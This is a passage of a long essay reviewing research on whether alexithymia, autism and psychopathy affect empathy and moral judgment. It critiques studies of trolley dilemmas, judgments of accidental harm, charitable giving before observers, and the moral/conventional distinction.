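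Alexithymia is a matter of degree, so any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Patil and Silani (2014), in *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, counted people as alexithymic if they scored 61 or more. Patil, Melsbach and colleagues (2016), in *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*, used a cut-off of 54.

Asking people to report on feelings they have trouble identifying may seem odd. Luminet and Nielson reply that totals on the Toronto scale agree well with those from a structured interview by a clinician, though the clinician also relies on what people say about themselves. The scale also shows little about how strong a person's emotions are. The Bermond-Vorst questionnaire separately measures how much emotional events arouse people and how much they fantasise. The combined score for these two is only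 weakly related to the Toronto total, so someone with a high Toronto score may still feel strong emotions.

A high score also doesn't show that someone was born this way. Besides neglect and trauma, possible causes include slow language development and parents who do not encourage children to talk about feelings, according to theories that Luminet and Nielson describe. Genes may also contribute, since PsyPost's *Sensory issues in autism may stem from co-occurring emotional blindness* mentions research on genes that influence the trait.

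Alexithymia is fairly stable in adults. People tend to keep their rank relative to others even when everyone's scores change. Some researchers have argued that alexithymia is mainly a reaction to distress, because depressed people score higher. But when depressed outpatients took medication, their depression and alexithymia both fell, and the drop in one did not explain the drop in the other. Stability in adults does not show that the trait is innate, because learned traits such as a regional accent are also fairly stable. The questionnaires that measure alexithymia require language, so they cannot be used to test whether newborns have it.

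### Pushing a stranger off a bridge

Patil and Silani asked 331 Italian-speaking adults, most of them young, to imagine a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. The participant can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. In a second story, toxic fumes are about to kill five patients, and flipping a switch would divert the fumes to a room with one patient. Participants rated how morally appropriate each act would be from 1 to 7. The average was 2.5 for pushing the stranger and 4.6 for flipping the switch.

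The psychologist Joshua Greene explains this difference with a "dual-process" model. The thought of pushing someone to his death sets off a strong emotional aversion. Flipping a switch is less upsetting, which makes it easier to act on the calculation that five deaths are worse than one. If Greene is right, people who feel little concern for the stranger should be more willing to push him.

People with more alexithymia found pushing more acceptable, but only slightly. Each extra point on the Toronto scale raised the odds of a higher rating by 2.5%, and the correlation was 0.14. On average, someone who scored 65 would rate pushing about half a point higher than someone who scored 45. The link with flipping the switch was almost as strong, at 1.7% per point, but was not quite statistically significant. The study therefore does not show that alexithymia matters more when the harm is up close.

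Patil and Silani also tested whether lower empathic concern explained the link between alexithymia and pushing. Alexithymia had a correlation of −0.125 with empathic concern, and empathic concern had one of −0.119 with approval of pushing. The size of the indirect effect is roughly the product of the two:

(−0.125) × (−0.119) ≈ 0.015.

This is close to the researchers' estimate of 0.0148 (95% confidence interval 0.0006 to 0.0448). The whole correlation between alexithymia and pushing is 0.14, so empathic concern accounts for only about a tenth of it, which is weak support for the causal claim in the paper's title. Patil and Silani acknowledge that their results could be false positives, because a sample of 331 can reliably detect only correlations above about 0.15.

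Even a strong link would be hard to interpret, because someone who would push the stranger may care a great deal about the five people on the track. Patil and Silani describe two routes to this choice. One is a weak aversion to harming the stranger, which could explain why people with psychopathic traits or damage to emotional areas of the brain often choose to push. The other is deliberation: people with better working memory are also more willing to sacrifice one person for several, and people under stress are less willing.

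A better test would include cases where the death achieves very little. Someone who would push a stranger to save five people might be acting out of concern for the five, but that can't explain a willingness to do it to save a parked car. Patil and colleagues make the related criticism that, with a single score, wanting to save the many counts as the opposite of not wanting to kill the one. They also concede that such dilemmas are contrived. People's answers to them are at best indirect evidence of how they treat others in real life.

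*The Impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Alexithymia on Judgments* (Brewer, Marsh and colleagues, 2015) reports a related finding by Patil and Silani that people with more alexithymia consider it more permissible to harm someone by accident. If a cook unknowingly serves nuts to a guest with an allergy, anyone judging the cook has to weigh her innocence against the guest's suffering, and a weaker reaction to the suffering would make it easier to excuse her. But excusing the cook is reasonable, so leniency about accidents is poor evidence of a moral failing.

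### Separating alexithymia from autism

Roughly half of autistic people have severe alexithymia, a far higher share than in the general population. According to the "alexithymia hypothesis", alexithymia, not autism itself, reduces empathy in some autistic people.

Bird, Silani and colleagues (2010), in *Empathic brain responses in insula are modulated by levels of alexithymia*, tested this with 18 autistic and 18 non-autistic men who had similar alexithymia scores. Each man lay in a scanner beside someone he knew, usually a partner, relative or friend, and could see that person's hand in a mirror. A coloured arrow showed whether the other person was about to get a painful or a painless shock, so the men did not have to read faces, which some autistic people find difficult.

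Men with more alexithymia tended to have a weaker response in the left anterior insula to the other person's pain. The correlation was −0.51 in the autistic group and −0.54 in the comparison group. Once the researchers took alexithymia into account, the two groups did not differ. But with only 18 men in the autistic group, a correlation of −0.51 is compatible with a true value from about −0.05 to −0.79. With groups this small, the study could also have missed a moderate effect of autism.

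The men also rated how unpleasant they found the other person's shocks, and these ratings were almost unrelated to alexithymia. Bird and colleagues suggest that men with high alexithymia may have worked out which answer was socially desirable. Or they may really have found the shocks unpleasant. We can't tell which from activity in the insula, because the studies of people who feel no pain showed how hard that activity is to interpret.

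Brewer and colleagues studied moral judgment in 25 autistic and 22 non-autistic adults, again with similar alexithymia scores. Participants read 100 statements, such as "I broke your phone on purpose", and rated how acceptable it would be to say each one to somebody. They also identified the emotion each statement would make them feel. The autistic and non-autistic groups gave similar ratings overall. But in the non-autistic group, participants with more alexithymia found upsetting statements more acceptable and pleasant ones, such as "I bought you a present", less acceptable. The correlation between alexithymia and unusual ratings was 0.72 among non-autistic participants and −0.05 among autistic participants.

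Brewer and colleagues suggest that the autistic participants relied on social rules they had learned, not on how the statements made them feel. If so, people can make ordinary moral judgments without consulting their own emotions. But Patil and colleagues point out that alexithymia varied less in the autistic group, which would make a link to moral judgment harder to detect.

The correlation in the non-autistic group is surprisingly large, about five times the one Patil and Silani found for pushing the stranger. Inattention could explain part of it. Someone who ticked boxes at random would rate both insults and presents as fairly acceptable, would often pick the wrong emotion, and would score about 60 on the Toronto scale. In a group of 22, one or two such people could noticeably inflate the correlation.

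Patil and colleagues gave sacrificial dilemmas to 15 autistic and 16 non-autistic adults and found no clear difference in how often the two groups chose to sacrifice someone. Within the autistic group, people with more alexithymia were more willing to sacrifice someone, and people with stronger autistic traits were less willing. They propose that alexithymia reduces concern for the victim, whereas autistic traits make the situation more distressing, so the two effects cancel out. This is a lot to infer from 15 people, and the link between alexithymia and lower concern was only marginally significant.

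### Has the alexithymia hypothesis held up?

No meta-analysis since 2023 appears to have tested the alexithymia hypothesis on empathy. *Emotional self-awareness in autism*, an earlier review by Huggins, Donnan and colleagues, covered 47 papers. Of the 41 studies that compared groups, 32 found that autistic people were less aware of their own emotions. Most of the studies relied on self-report, and they do not show that lower awareness reduces empathy.

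Individual studies disagree about how alexithymia relates to empathy. *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism* describes one in which alexithymia helped to explain both personal distress and empathic concern, beyond what an autism diagnosis explained. In another study, it helped to explain differences in sharing other people's feelings but not in understanding them. In *Trait Autism is a Better Predictor of Empathy than Alexithymia*, autistic traits predicted empathy better than alexithymia did. People with more autistic traits shared others' feelings more, and in one of the two main analyses, so did people with more alexithymia.

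Research on recognising emotions is equally mixed. *Autistic traits, alexithymia, and emotion recognition of human and anime faces* (2025) found that alexithymia fully accounted for the link between autistic traits and difficulty reading human faces. But *No association between alexithymia and emotion recognition or theory of mind* (Moraitopoulou, Pickard and colleagues, 2024) found no such role in adolescents. *Alexithymia and Social Cognition in the General Population* links alexithymia to weaker mentalising but not to difficulty recognising emotions in moving faces.

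Poor measurement may explain some of the disagreement. Brett, Jarvers and colleagues (2025) note a lack of alexithymia questionnaires validated for autistic people in *Characterizing the Nature of Alexithymia in Autistic Adults*. *Alexithymic and Autistic Traits in Children and Adolescents* raises similar doubts about studies of children.

Another explanation is that the parts of alexithymia have different effects. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a questionnaire study of 713 Chinese university students. Those with stronger autistic traits reported slightly less empathic concern. When the researchers accounted for all three parts of alexithymia, this link barely changed, from −0.11 to −0.10. Alexithymia probably explains some differences in how autistic and non-autistic people respond to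 others, but the claim that it explains all of them has not held up.

### Weak feelings or unrecognised ones?

The same survey tested more directly whether people need to identify their own feelings to care about others. Students who had trouble identifying their feelings reported about as much empathic concern as anyone else (the correlation was −0.02), but more personal distress (0.36), meaning anxiety or upset when other people suffer. Students who scored higher on externally oriented thinking reported slightly less concern (−0.15).

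The cause of this last link is unclear. People who find inner lives uninteresting may ignore their own feelings and other people's, or a neglectful childhood could lead to both. Luminet and Nielson report doubts that the statements on externally oriented thinking are valid outside Western cultures.

Questionnaires may also underestimate concern in people who cannot read their own feelings. One item asks whether respondents feel protective when they see someone being taken advantage of. A woman who always steps in, but has never thought of what she feels as protectiveness, might answer no. This problem was probably small in the survey by Wang and colleagues, because difficulty identifying feelings was almost unrelated to concern.

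Brain scans do not depend on what people say, but their results are mixed. According to *The alexithymic brain*, part of the insula responds more strongly in people with more alexithymia when they feel pain or see pictures of painful events, but more weakly when they imagine a partner's pain. *No Words for Feelings?* compared 24 highly alexithymic adults with 26 controls. The alexithymic group shared other people's emotions less. When they tried to work out what others felt, several brain areas were more active than in the controls, perhaps because the task took them more effort.

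Some people with high alexithymia may therefore have weak vicarious responses, while others may have strong ones that they experience as general discomfort. Either could affect their behavior. Patil and Silani cite an experiment on real decisions in which people with more alexithymia reported less distress at another person's suffering and were less motivated to relieve it.

Most of this evidence is about how well people can access their emotional signals. The Toronto scale identifies people who have trouble recognising or attending to their feelings, and none of these studies found a group that lacked vicarious responses altogether. Evidence from alexithymia therefore can't show whether moral learning needs such responses.

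The evidence suggests that people can care about others without reading their own emotions well. If Patil and Silani's correlation of −0.125 is right, someone whose alexithymia is one standard deviation above average still has about a 45% chance of having above-average empathic concern. This counts against any version of simulation theory in which people must identify a feeling in themselves before they can care about it in someone else. It fits a version in which having the feeling is enough, and it also fits Byrnes's proposal that older parts of the brain respond directly to signals of stress or pleasure, whether or not the person can name them.

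## Does moral learning need social reward or easy mentalising?

Parents teach children how to behave partly by smiling at them, praising them and playing with them. A child who finds these less rewarding might be slower to pick up her parents' values. If she also has trouble working out what other people believe or want, she may not notice when she has upset someone. Psychologists have proposed both differences as explanations of autism, though critics dispute both proposals.

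### Are social rewards weaker?

According to the social motivation theory, which Coralie Chevallier and colleagues set out in 2012, a baby who gets less pleasure from faces and voices pays less attention to them. She therefore gets less practice with people and becomes less skilled at understanding them.

The evidence from brain scans is mixed. *Autistic traits modulate neural and behavioral responses to social vs nonsocial rewards* (Haffey, Hsu and Chakrabarti, 2025) cites studies in which the brain's reward regions responded less to social rewards in autistic adults, and one exception. It also cites a 2018 meta-analysis by Clements and colleagues, which found atypical responses to both social and non-social rewards. If autistic people also respond unusually to rewards such as money, the difference may not be specifically social.

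Haffey and colleagues showed 37 adults pleasant pictures of people, such as wedding photographs, and of things, such as food. Those with more autistic traits gave the pictures of people lower ratings. But the researchers did not ask whether anyone had an autism diagnosis, and they asked participants to rate how happy each picture was. Someone who rated a stranger's wedding as only moderately happy could still love seeing her own friends.

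Jaswal and Akhtar reply that autistic people say they want relationships. This counts against the claim that autistic people lack social motivation, but it doesn't rule out a smaller difference in motivation. In *Why Autistic Sociality is Different*, Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz (2023) reject the claim that autistic people have a social deficit, but they accept that social motivation may be slightly lower in autism, or different in ways nobody understands well.

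### Is mentalising harder?

Leslie, Mallon and DiCorcia (2006), in *Transgressors, victims, and cry babies*, gave two standard false-belief tasks to 19 autistic children aged 7 to 16. Only one child passed both, although most children pass such tasks by about age five. Language was part of the reason the autistic children did poorly, as it was for blind children. Their average verbal age was about six, and those with larger vocabularies did better.

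Many autistic adults pass these tasks, but perhaps in a different way. *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism* (Moran, Young and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which autistic adults correctly said what a mistaken person would do. Even infants look ahead to where the person is about to act, but these adults did not.

According to the "double empathy" reply, the misunderstanding goes both ways. An autistic woman may misread a colleague's polite smile, and the colleague may mistake her flat tone for boredom, but psychologists usually test only the autistic person. If the reply is right, two autistic people should understand each other better than an autistic and a non-autistic person do. Double empathy could explain many everyday misunderstandings, but it explains less well why an autistic 12-year-old can't say where a doll will look for a marble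 that somebody has moved, since the doll has no facial expression or tone of voice to misread.

### Hair-pulling and cookies

In 1996, James Blair tested whether autistic children distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pajamas to school. One group of children passed false-belief tasks and the other failed them. Leslie and colleagues report that both groups made the distinction. If children had to take the victim's perspective to see that harm is wrong, the group that failed should have treated the two kinds of act much alike.

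Leslie and colleagues saw another possible explanation, that the children were calling anything "bad" if it led to tears, since hitting makes people cry and wearing pajamas doesn't. To test this, they wrote "cry baby" stories. In one, James and Tammy have a cookie each, but James wants both. Tammy eats her own cookie and James bursts into tears. A child who reacts only to tears would say that Tammy did something bad.

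The researchers read these stories to 17 autistic children, none of whom had passed both false-belief tasks, and to 15 typically developing children aged four and five. The children also heard about a girl who pulls another girl's hair and a boy who goes to school in pajamas. They scored each act from −1 for wrong to +1 for fine. When the teacher gave permission, both groups gave the breaches of convention an average of 0 and the moral wrongs an average of −0.41. Both groups judged the cry-baby stories much more favourably than the hair-pulling.

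These results show only part of the usual pattern. The teacher's permission softened the children's judgments of hair-pulling about as much as their judgments of pajamas. Ten of the 17 autistic children heard only one story of each kind. The autistic children were also about 12 on average, so the study can't show whether they learned the distinction late, as blind children do with false beliefs.

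The autistic children might also have been applying rules they had memorised. Adults often tell children not to pull hair, and rarely tell them not to eat their own cookies. But a child who relied only on memorised rules would also have to learn which of them a teacher can cancel.

Blair's explanation is that autistic children have a normal bodily reaction to other people's distress, which could make hurting people unpleasant for them even if they can't work out what the victim believes. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay*, a review of research on moral cognition, also describes autistic people's bodily responses to suffering as unimpaired. But Leslie and colleagues cite observations that autistic children showed little empathy even when their own mothers were in distress. Both could be right, because a child may react physically without showing it on her face.

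If Blair is right, an innate response to distress may teach children that hurting people is wrong. The cry-baby stories suggest that children who have learned this no longer condemn every act that makes someone cry.

### Blaming people for accidents

Moran and colleagues asked 13 autistic and 15 non-autistic adults to judge 24 short stories. The person in each story either did or didn't expect to cause harm, and somebody either died or was unharmed. In one story about an accident, someone in a chemical factory mistakes a white powder for sugar. Participants rated each action from 1 (completely forbidden) to 7 (completely permissible).

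The two groups gave similar ratings to deliberate harm, failed attempts and harmless acts, but the autistic adults judged accidents more harshly. The difference was about 1.1 standard deviations, but because the groups were small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.9. The autistic adults had done about as well as a comparison group on a false-belief test. They could apparently work out that someone had made an innocent mistake, but gave this less weight when the mistake had killed somebody.

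People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, are unusually lenient about failed attempts to harm in the same stories. Because the two groups show different patterns, difficulty with the test is unlikely to be the only reason the autistic adults judged accidents harshly.

Their answers aren't necessarily mistaken, either, since a visitor to a chemical factory arguably should check what is in the sugar bowl. In *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children*, Dempsey, Moore and colleagues (2022) object that many researchers treat subtle differences in autistic people's moral judgments as deficits.

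Studies of children had similar results to Moran's. In *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment*, Fadda, Parisi and colleagues (2016) told 30 autistic and 30 typically developing children about one character who meant well but did harm and another who meant harm but did none, then asked which was naughtier. Hu, Pereira and colleagues, in *Right Temporoparietal Junction Underlies Avoidance of Moral Transgression in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, list this among several studies in which autistic people judged more by consequences. But they also cite one in which people with Asperger's syndrome, a former diagnosis now included in autism, were more sensitive to intentions than the comparison group.

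When autistic people judge accidents harshly, this does not suggest that they are indifferent to victims. In most people, graphic descriptions of an injury lead to harsher punishment only if the harm was deliberate. *Emotional descriptions increase accidental harm punishment and its cortico-limbic signatures* reports that in autistic people such descriptions also increase punishment for accidents. Patil and colleagues describe one possible explanation, that autistic people react strongly to the victim's suffering but have a less robust sense of the harmdoer's innocence to counter that reaction.

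Results from sacrificial dilemmas are less consistent. In *Selective impairment of cognitive empathy for moral judgment in adults*, autistic adults were more willing than others to sacrifice one person to save several, and they reported weaker emotional reactions. Patil and colleagues found no clear difference in willingness, and alexithymia could explain some of the weaker reactions.

### Giving with and without an audience

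Moral conduct can depend on who is watching. The Transmitter's *Peer pressure* describes an experiment by Izuma and colleagues, who gave $45 each to 10 autistic people and 11 non-autistic people. Participants accepted or refused 50 proposals to donate some of the money to UNICEF, knowing that one of their choices would count. Some proposals were good value, such as giving up $4 for the charity to receive $16, and others were poor value.

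When they were alone, the autistic participants gave only slightly less than the others. The researchers later told everyone that, because of a computer error, someone would have to watch and record their choices. The non-autistic participants then accepted more of the proposals, but the autistic participants did not. Both groups worked faster on a simple attention test when someone was watching, so the autistic participants had noticed the observer.

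A similar difference appears in flattery. Chevallier, Molesworth and Happé (2012), in *Diminished Social Motivation Negatively Impacts Reputation Management*, asked children to rate pictures. The experimenter then said she had drawn one of them and asked again. Non-autistic children raised their ratings of her picture, and autistic children did not. The researchers think this happened because the autistic children were less interested in pleasing people. These children may also have thought it wrong to say something untrue.

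Someone might fail to impress an audience because she doesn't realise what it will think of her, or because she doesn't much care. *Reputation management* (2013) helps to separate these explanations. The study's 19 autistic adults, like those in Izuma's, gave no more to charity when someone was watching. They did give more when the observer was the recipient and would later have a chance to give them money, though the increase was smaller than among the 20 non-autistic adults. At least some autistic people can therefore manage their reputation when there is a practical benefit. The researchers suggest that autistic people expect less in return from others.

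Results for children are less clear. In *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum*, autistic children gave fewer points to an anonymous player when someone was watching, but the observer made no difference to how much typical children gave. When the researchers made the risk to reputation explicit, some autistic children did protect theirs, and the two groups did not differ.

Averages may also hide differences between autistic people. *Audience effects* estimates that about 30% of autistic people have social anxiety disorder, which tends to make people more sensitive to an audience. A group could include people who ignore the observer and others who worry a great deal about being judged.

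*Reduced social preferences in autism* casts doubt on the idea that autistic people are as generous as others in private. Autistic participants gave unusually little to charities that help people, compared with charities for mental health, animals or the environment. They also gave about the same amount to every charity for people, and said that the pictures and descriptions had influenced them less. They may care less about human strangers, or emotional appeals may work less well on them. Mental health charities help people too, so the results don't show a general indifference to human beings.

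### Refusing tainted money

Hu and colleagues tested whether people would take money for supporting something they thought was wrong. Their participants, 20 autistic and 28 non-autistic people in Brazil aged 14 to 25, considered 256 offers. In half of these, participants could give up one to eight reais so that a children's charity would receive four to 32 reais. In the other half, they could gain one to eight reais, but an organisation that aimed to exterminate stray cats and dogs would receive four to 32 reais. The researchers chose one offer at random and carried out the participant's decision.

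The autistic participants refused more than 85% of the tainted offers and accepted about 60% of the charitable ones. They gave to the charity about as readily as the comparison group, but refused tainted money more often. The difference was clearest when nobody was watching, when their odds of refusing were about 64 times those of the comparison group, although the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 1,300.

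An audience raised the comparison group's odds of making the moral choice by 16%, so someone who made it 60% of the time alone would make it about 64% of the time in front of an observer. The autistic group showed no clear change. A wish to look good therefore can't explain why the autistic group refused more often in private.

Hu and colleagues used a mathematical model to investigate why they refused. In simplified form, when nobody is watching, it gives a tainted offer the value

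value = *a* × (participant's gain) + *b* × (organisation's gain).

The weight *a* averaged 0.9 in the comparison group and −9.3 in the autistic group, and *b* averaged −4.9 and −11.5. Taken literally, these weights mean that the prospect of earning more made a tainted offer less attractive to the autistic participants. But both gains are always positive, and the formula has no separate term for refusing on principle, so someone who turned down every offer without looking at the amounts would also get negative weights. The model therefore can't distinguish someone who weighs the harm heavily from someone who has decided never to help kill animals.

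The researchers also consider whether the autistic participants were just inflexible, but point out that this fits poorly with the participants' willingness to consider the charitable offers case by case. Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz object that Hu and colleagues treat an admirable reluctance to take a bribe as a symptom.

The autistic participants may have disliked the cause more than the others did. Both groups rated it close to 0 on a scale from 0 to 10, so the scale could not show a stronger dislike. In addition, the victims were animals, so a similar experiment with human victims might turn out differently.

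### Do autistic people want less approval?

Byrnes's conjecture about autism could connect these results. If many autistic people avoid eye contact because they find it overwhelming, they may have a weaker drive for approval but fairly typical compassion.

The experiments with observers fit this conjecture, but they also fit difficulty with mentalising or a low expectation of being repaid. The refusal of tainted money is harder to interpret, because Byrnes thinks the drive for approval leads people to follow norms, so a weak drive should make people less strict about them. Compassion for the animals could explain the refusals instead. A weak drive for approval should show up more clearly in attitudes to rules that protect nobody, such as rules about pajamas. Leslie and colleagues found that autistic children seemed to care less about breaches of convention, but the difference was not statistically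 significant.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes also suggests that the drive for approval makes people seek prestige and a separate drive to feel feared makes them seek dominance. Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz propose that autistic people are less interested in social status in general. They cite memoirs, online discussions and interviews with autistic teenagers, some of whom said they would rather be true to themselves than cool. They also cite an experiment in which autistic children were less likely to go along with other people's wrong answers about the lengths of lines. In another experiment, however, autistic adults were as likely as non-autistic adults to change their answers about which words they had seen earlier.

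Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz found no direct studies of status-seeking in autism. They note that some autistic people are happy with the military's strict ranks, and that non-autistic people also complain online about hierarchies at work. Autistic people who write about hating office politics may not be typical. Even if autistic people seek status less, they might do so because they value equality or prefer to spend time on other interests, rather than because approval feels less rewarding.

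A good test of Byrnes's conjecture would measure compassion and the desire for approval in the same people. Researchers could ask participants to give up money to spare a stranger discomfort, sometimes anonymously and sometimes in front of someone whose good opinion they might want. They could tell participants what the observer would think of each choice, so that nobody had to guess. If autistic participants helped as much as others in private but still responded less to the observer, difficulty with mentalising would be a poor explanation for the difference.

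Researchers could test the part about eye contact by varying how people receive praise. If Byrnes's conjecture is right, a written compliment should lose less of its appeal for autistic people than one given face to face. To test interest in status, researchers could let people pay for a higher place on a public leaderboard that brings no other benefit.

These experiments would need more people, because a study needs about 64 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The donation experiment by Izuma and colleagues had 10 autistic participants, the one by Hu and colleagues had 20, and *Reputation management* had 19.

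### What depends on intentions or reputation?

People have to think about other minds to forgive an innocent mistake, to blame someone for a failed attempt at murder, or to tell a lie from an honest error. Autistic people's moral judgements seem to differ most clearly from others' when someone with innocent intentions causes a terrible outcome. Judging that it is wrong to pull someone's hair takes less mentalising, and children who fail false-belief tasks can do it.

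A concern for reputation can explain why people flatter others and give more in front of an audience. It explains much less about why they donate when nobody is watching or refuse tainted money in private. These results suggest that people can behave morally without being strongly motivated by an observer's approval at the time.

They don't show that children could learn morality without approval. Even if approval is less rewarding for autistic people on average, few if any of them are completely indifferent to it. In the simple learning rule that illustrated Byrnes's argument about empathy, halving a reward only halves the value that a child eventually learns. Years of praise that is less rewarding might therefore still teach an autistic child a good deal. Mentalising is also a matter of degree, and a child who can't predict what a mistaken person will do may still know that a crying person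 is unhappy.

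## Do people with psychopathy know right from wrong?

In 1837 the physician James Prichard described psychopathy as "moral insanity" (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016, *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*). Many people still assume that people with psychopathy can't tell right from wrong. If that is true, children may have to care about others to learn which acts are wrong. But if people with psychopathy do know right from wrong, moral judgment and moral concern need not develop together.

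### Two ways of measuring psychopathy

In prisons and secure hospitals, researchers usually use the 20-item checklist, which relies partly on the offender's files. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser explain in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care* (2010) that its items fall into two groups. One covers charm, shallow emotion and lack of guilt, and the other covers impulsiveness, early behavior problems and living off other people. Two offenders can therefore get the same total even if one is much colder than the other.

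Most students and other volunteers have no criminal file, so researchers ask them to rate themselves on questionnaires. Few of them would reach the checklist's cut-off, so a community study mostly compares people who have few psychopathic traits with people who have slightly more. If moral judgment changes only at very high levels, such a study will miss the change. Volunteers can also lie about themselves, and lying easily is itself a psychopathic trait. In prison studies, the comparison group is usually other offenders, who have also done serious harm, and participants may suspect that their answers could affect their release.

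Marshall and colleagues pooled studies of moral judgment and found no clear difference between prison and community results. The choice of psychopathy questionnaire mattered more. In sacrificial dilemmas such as the runaway trolley, scores on one questionnaire had an average correlation of 0.30 with willingness to sacrifice someone, compared with 0.06 for another. Results can therefore differ between two community studies as easily as between a community study and a prison study.

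### Pajamas and murder charges

In 1995 James Blair gave the moral/conventional task to 10 offenders with psychopathy and 10 without. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all of them faced charges of murder or manslaughter. The offenders without psychopathy distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention, as most adults do, but those with psychopathy treated both the same way.

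Blair thinks that people with psychopathy never learned to find other people's distress unpleasant, so for them a rule against hitting is just another rule. But the philosopher Neil Levy points out in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014) that they tended to call every act wrong, even wearing pajamas, no matter who permitted it. Blair's account might lead one to expect the opposite, that they would say hitting is fine if the teacher allows it.

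Offenders who hope for release have a reason to condemn every transgression. The offenders without psychopathy presumably had the same reason, yet they still treated the conventions as mere rules. Blair's supporters could also argue that anyone who understood the difference between moral and conventional rules would see that condemning someone for wearing pajamas in the wrong place wouldn't impress anyone. But manipulation is part of psychopathy, so the psychopathic offenders may have tried harder to look reformed.

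A study with 10 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?* (Larsen, 2020) reports that Blair could not fully replicate the result in a second study of adults or in a study of children, although the Stanford Encyclopedia describes the children's results as similar. Cima and colleagues write that young people with psychopathic traits seem to err in the other direction, calling most acts permissible. It isn't obvious why a lack of emotion would make adults too strict and children too lenient.

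The original study has nevertheless been influential. Larsen notes that by May 2019 it had 1,723 citations, compared with 346 and 163 for the two follow-ups. Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths, critics of psychopathy research, complain that philosophers rely on Blair's work without good reason.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task so that 109 offenders had to classify each act as either a moral or a conventional wrong. Anyone who called every act a moral wrong would misclassify all the conventional ones. Total scores on the psychopathy checklist did not predict how well the offenders did, but IQ and scores on some parts of the checklist did.

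Levy objects that the new format may have inflated the offenders' performance. People given a forced choice learn from it that there are two kinds of wrong, which they might never notice unprompted. Levy also points out that offenders who scored high on the checklist's emotional items did worse. Blair's theory predicts this, but researchers who test several parts of a checklist will sometimes find a link by chance.

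### "Know but don't care"

Cima and colleagues gave 21 sacrificial dilemmas to 14 offenders with psychopathy, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. Seven of the dilemmas involved indirect harm, such as flipping the switch, and 14 involved harm up close, such as pushing the stranger off the footbridge. In a separate stress test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other offenders and the men with no convictions, but not in the offenders with psychopathy.

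Greene's dual-process model predicts that men with such weak emotional reactions would be more willing to push. But all three groups accepted indirect harm more often than harm done up close, and the groups did not differ significantly. The paper concluded that people with psychopathy know right from wrong but don't care.

The evidence for "know" is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A comparison of 14 men with 35 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. In four of the 11 dilemmas where close-up harm would help other people, the psychopathic group said yes 20 to 40 percentage points more often. Moreover, the researchers asked "Would you do it?", which is a question about conduct rather than judgment. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students answered both kinds of question. Those with more psychopathic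 traits differed in what they said they would do but not in what they judged acceptable.

Cima and colleagues separately asked how important it is to keep promises and not to steal, and the three groups gave similar answers. But most people know which answers an interviewer expects to those questions. Answers to the dilemmas are harder to fake because few people have learned an approved one.

The study didn't measure concern for others. The researchers inferred from the men's crimes and weak emotional reactions that they "don't care". The crimes alone can't show this, since 35% of the offenders without psychopathy had committed murder, compared with 29% of those with it.

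Researchers nevertheless came to see a "puzzling dissociation" between normal moral knowledge and immoral behavior in psychopathy (Young, Koenigs and colleagues, 2012). An online experiment in *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, tests this idea more directly. Some participants said whether they personally found various actions acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. If they knew the usual standards and merely rejected them, only the personal answers should have differed.

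### The pooled evidence

Marshall and colleagues combined 27 samples totaling 4,376 people and found an average correlation of 0.14 between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22). If that figure is right, someone whose psychopathy is one standard deviation above average has about a 56% chance of giving more unusual answers than average, compared with 50% for someone with average psychopathy.

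The true correlation may be even lower, because the average was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. Results also ranged from −0.41 in one sample to 0.67 in another, so an average describes them poorly.

For sacrificial dilemmas alone, the correlation was 0.16. The researchers counted sacrificing one person to save several as the unusual answer, but many philosophers defend that choice, so it is weak evidence of moral ignorance. For tests of moral reasoning, the correlation was 0.10, which is not clearly different from zero. In one of these tests, people judge whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and are scored on the reasons they consider important. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to general principles such as human rights (a correlation of −0.22).

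Marshall and colleagues did not include the moral/conventional task, so their results can't settle Blair's dispute with Aharoni and colleagues. But if the correlation between psychopathy and errors on that task were also as small as 0.14, a study of 109 offenders would miss it about 70% of the time.

A separate analysis of six studies produced a somewhat stronger result. Participants had rated how much various considerations matter when they decide whether something is wrong. Those with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to whether anyone was harmed (correlation −0.26). They also gave less weight to fairness, purity and authority (−0.14 to −0.17), but the difference between harm and the others was not statistically significant. These ratings come closer to measuring moral concern than the dilemmas do, because people can recognise that an act is harmful and still think that harm matters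 less.

Averages may also hide effects that cancel out. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) reports that among 60 offenders, different parts of the checklist predicted opposite decisions in sacrificial dilemmas. A total score would then show little or no effect even if each part had a real one.

Researchers may also have been asking about the wrong kinds of harm. Cardinale and Marsh, in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015), argue that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling anything. When they asked volunteers separately about causing physical harm and emotional distress, psychopathy affected judgments about distress. Someone who doesn't respond to fear can still see a broken arm, so they may learn more easily that breaking someone's arm is wrong than that frightening someone is wrong.

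### What does the moral/conventional task measure?

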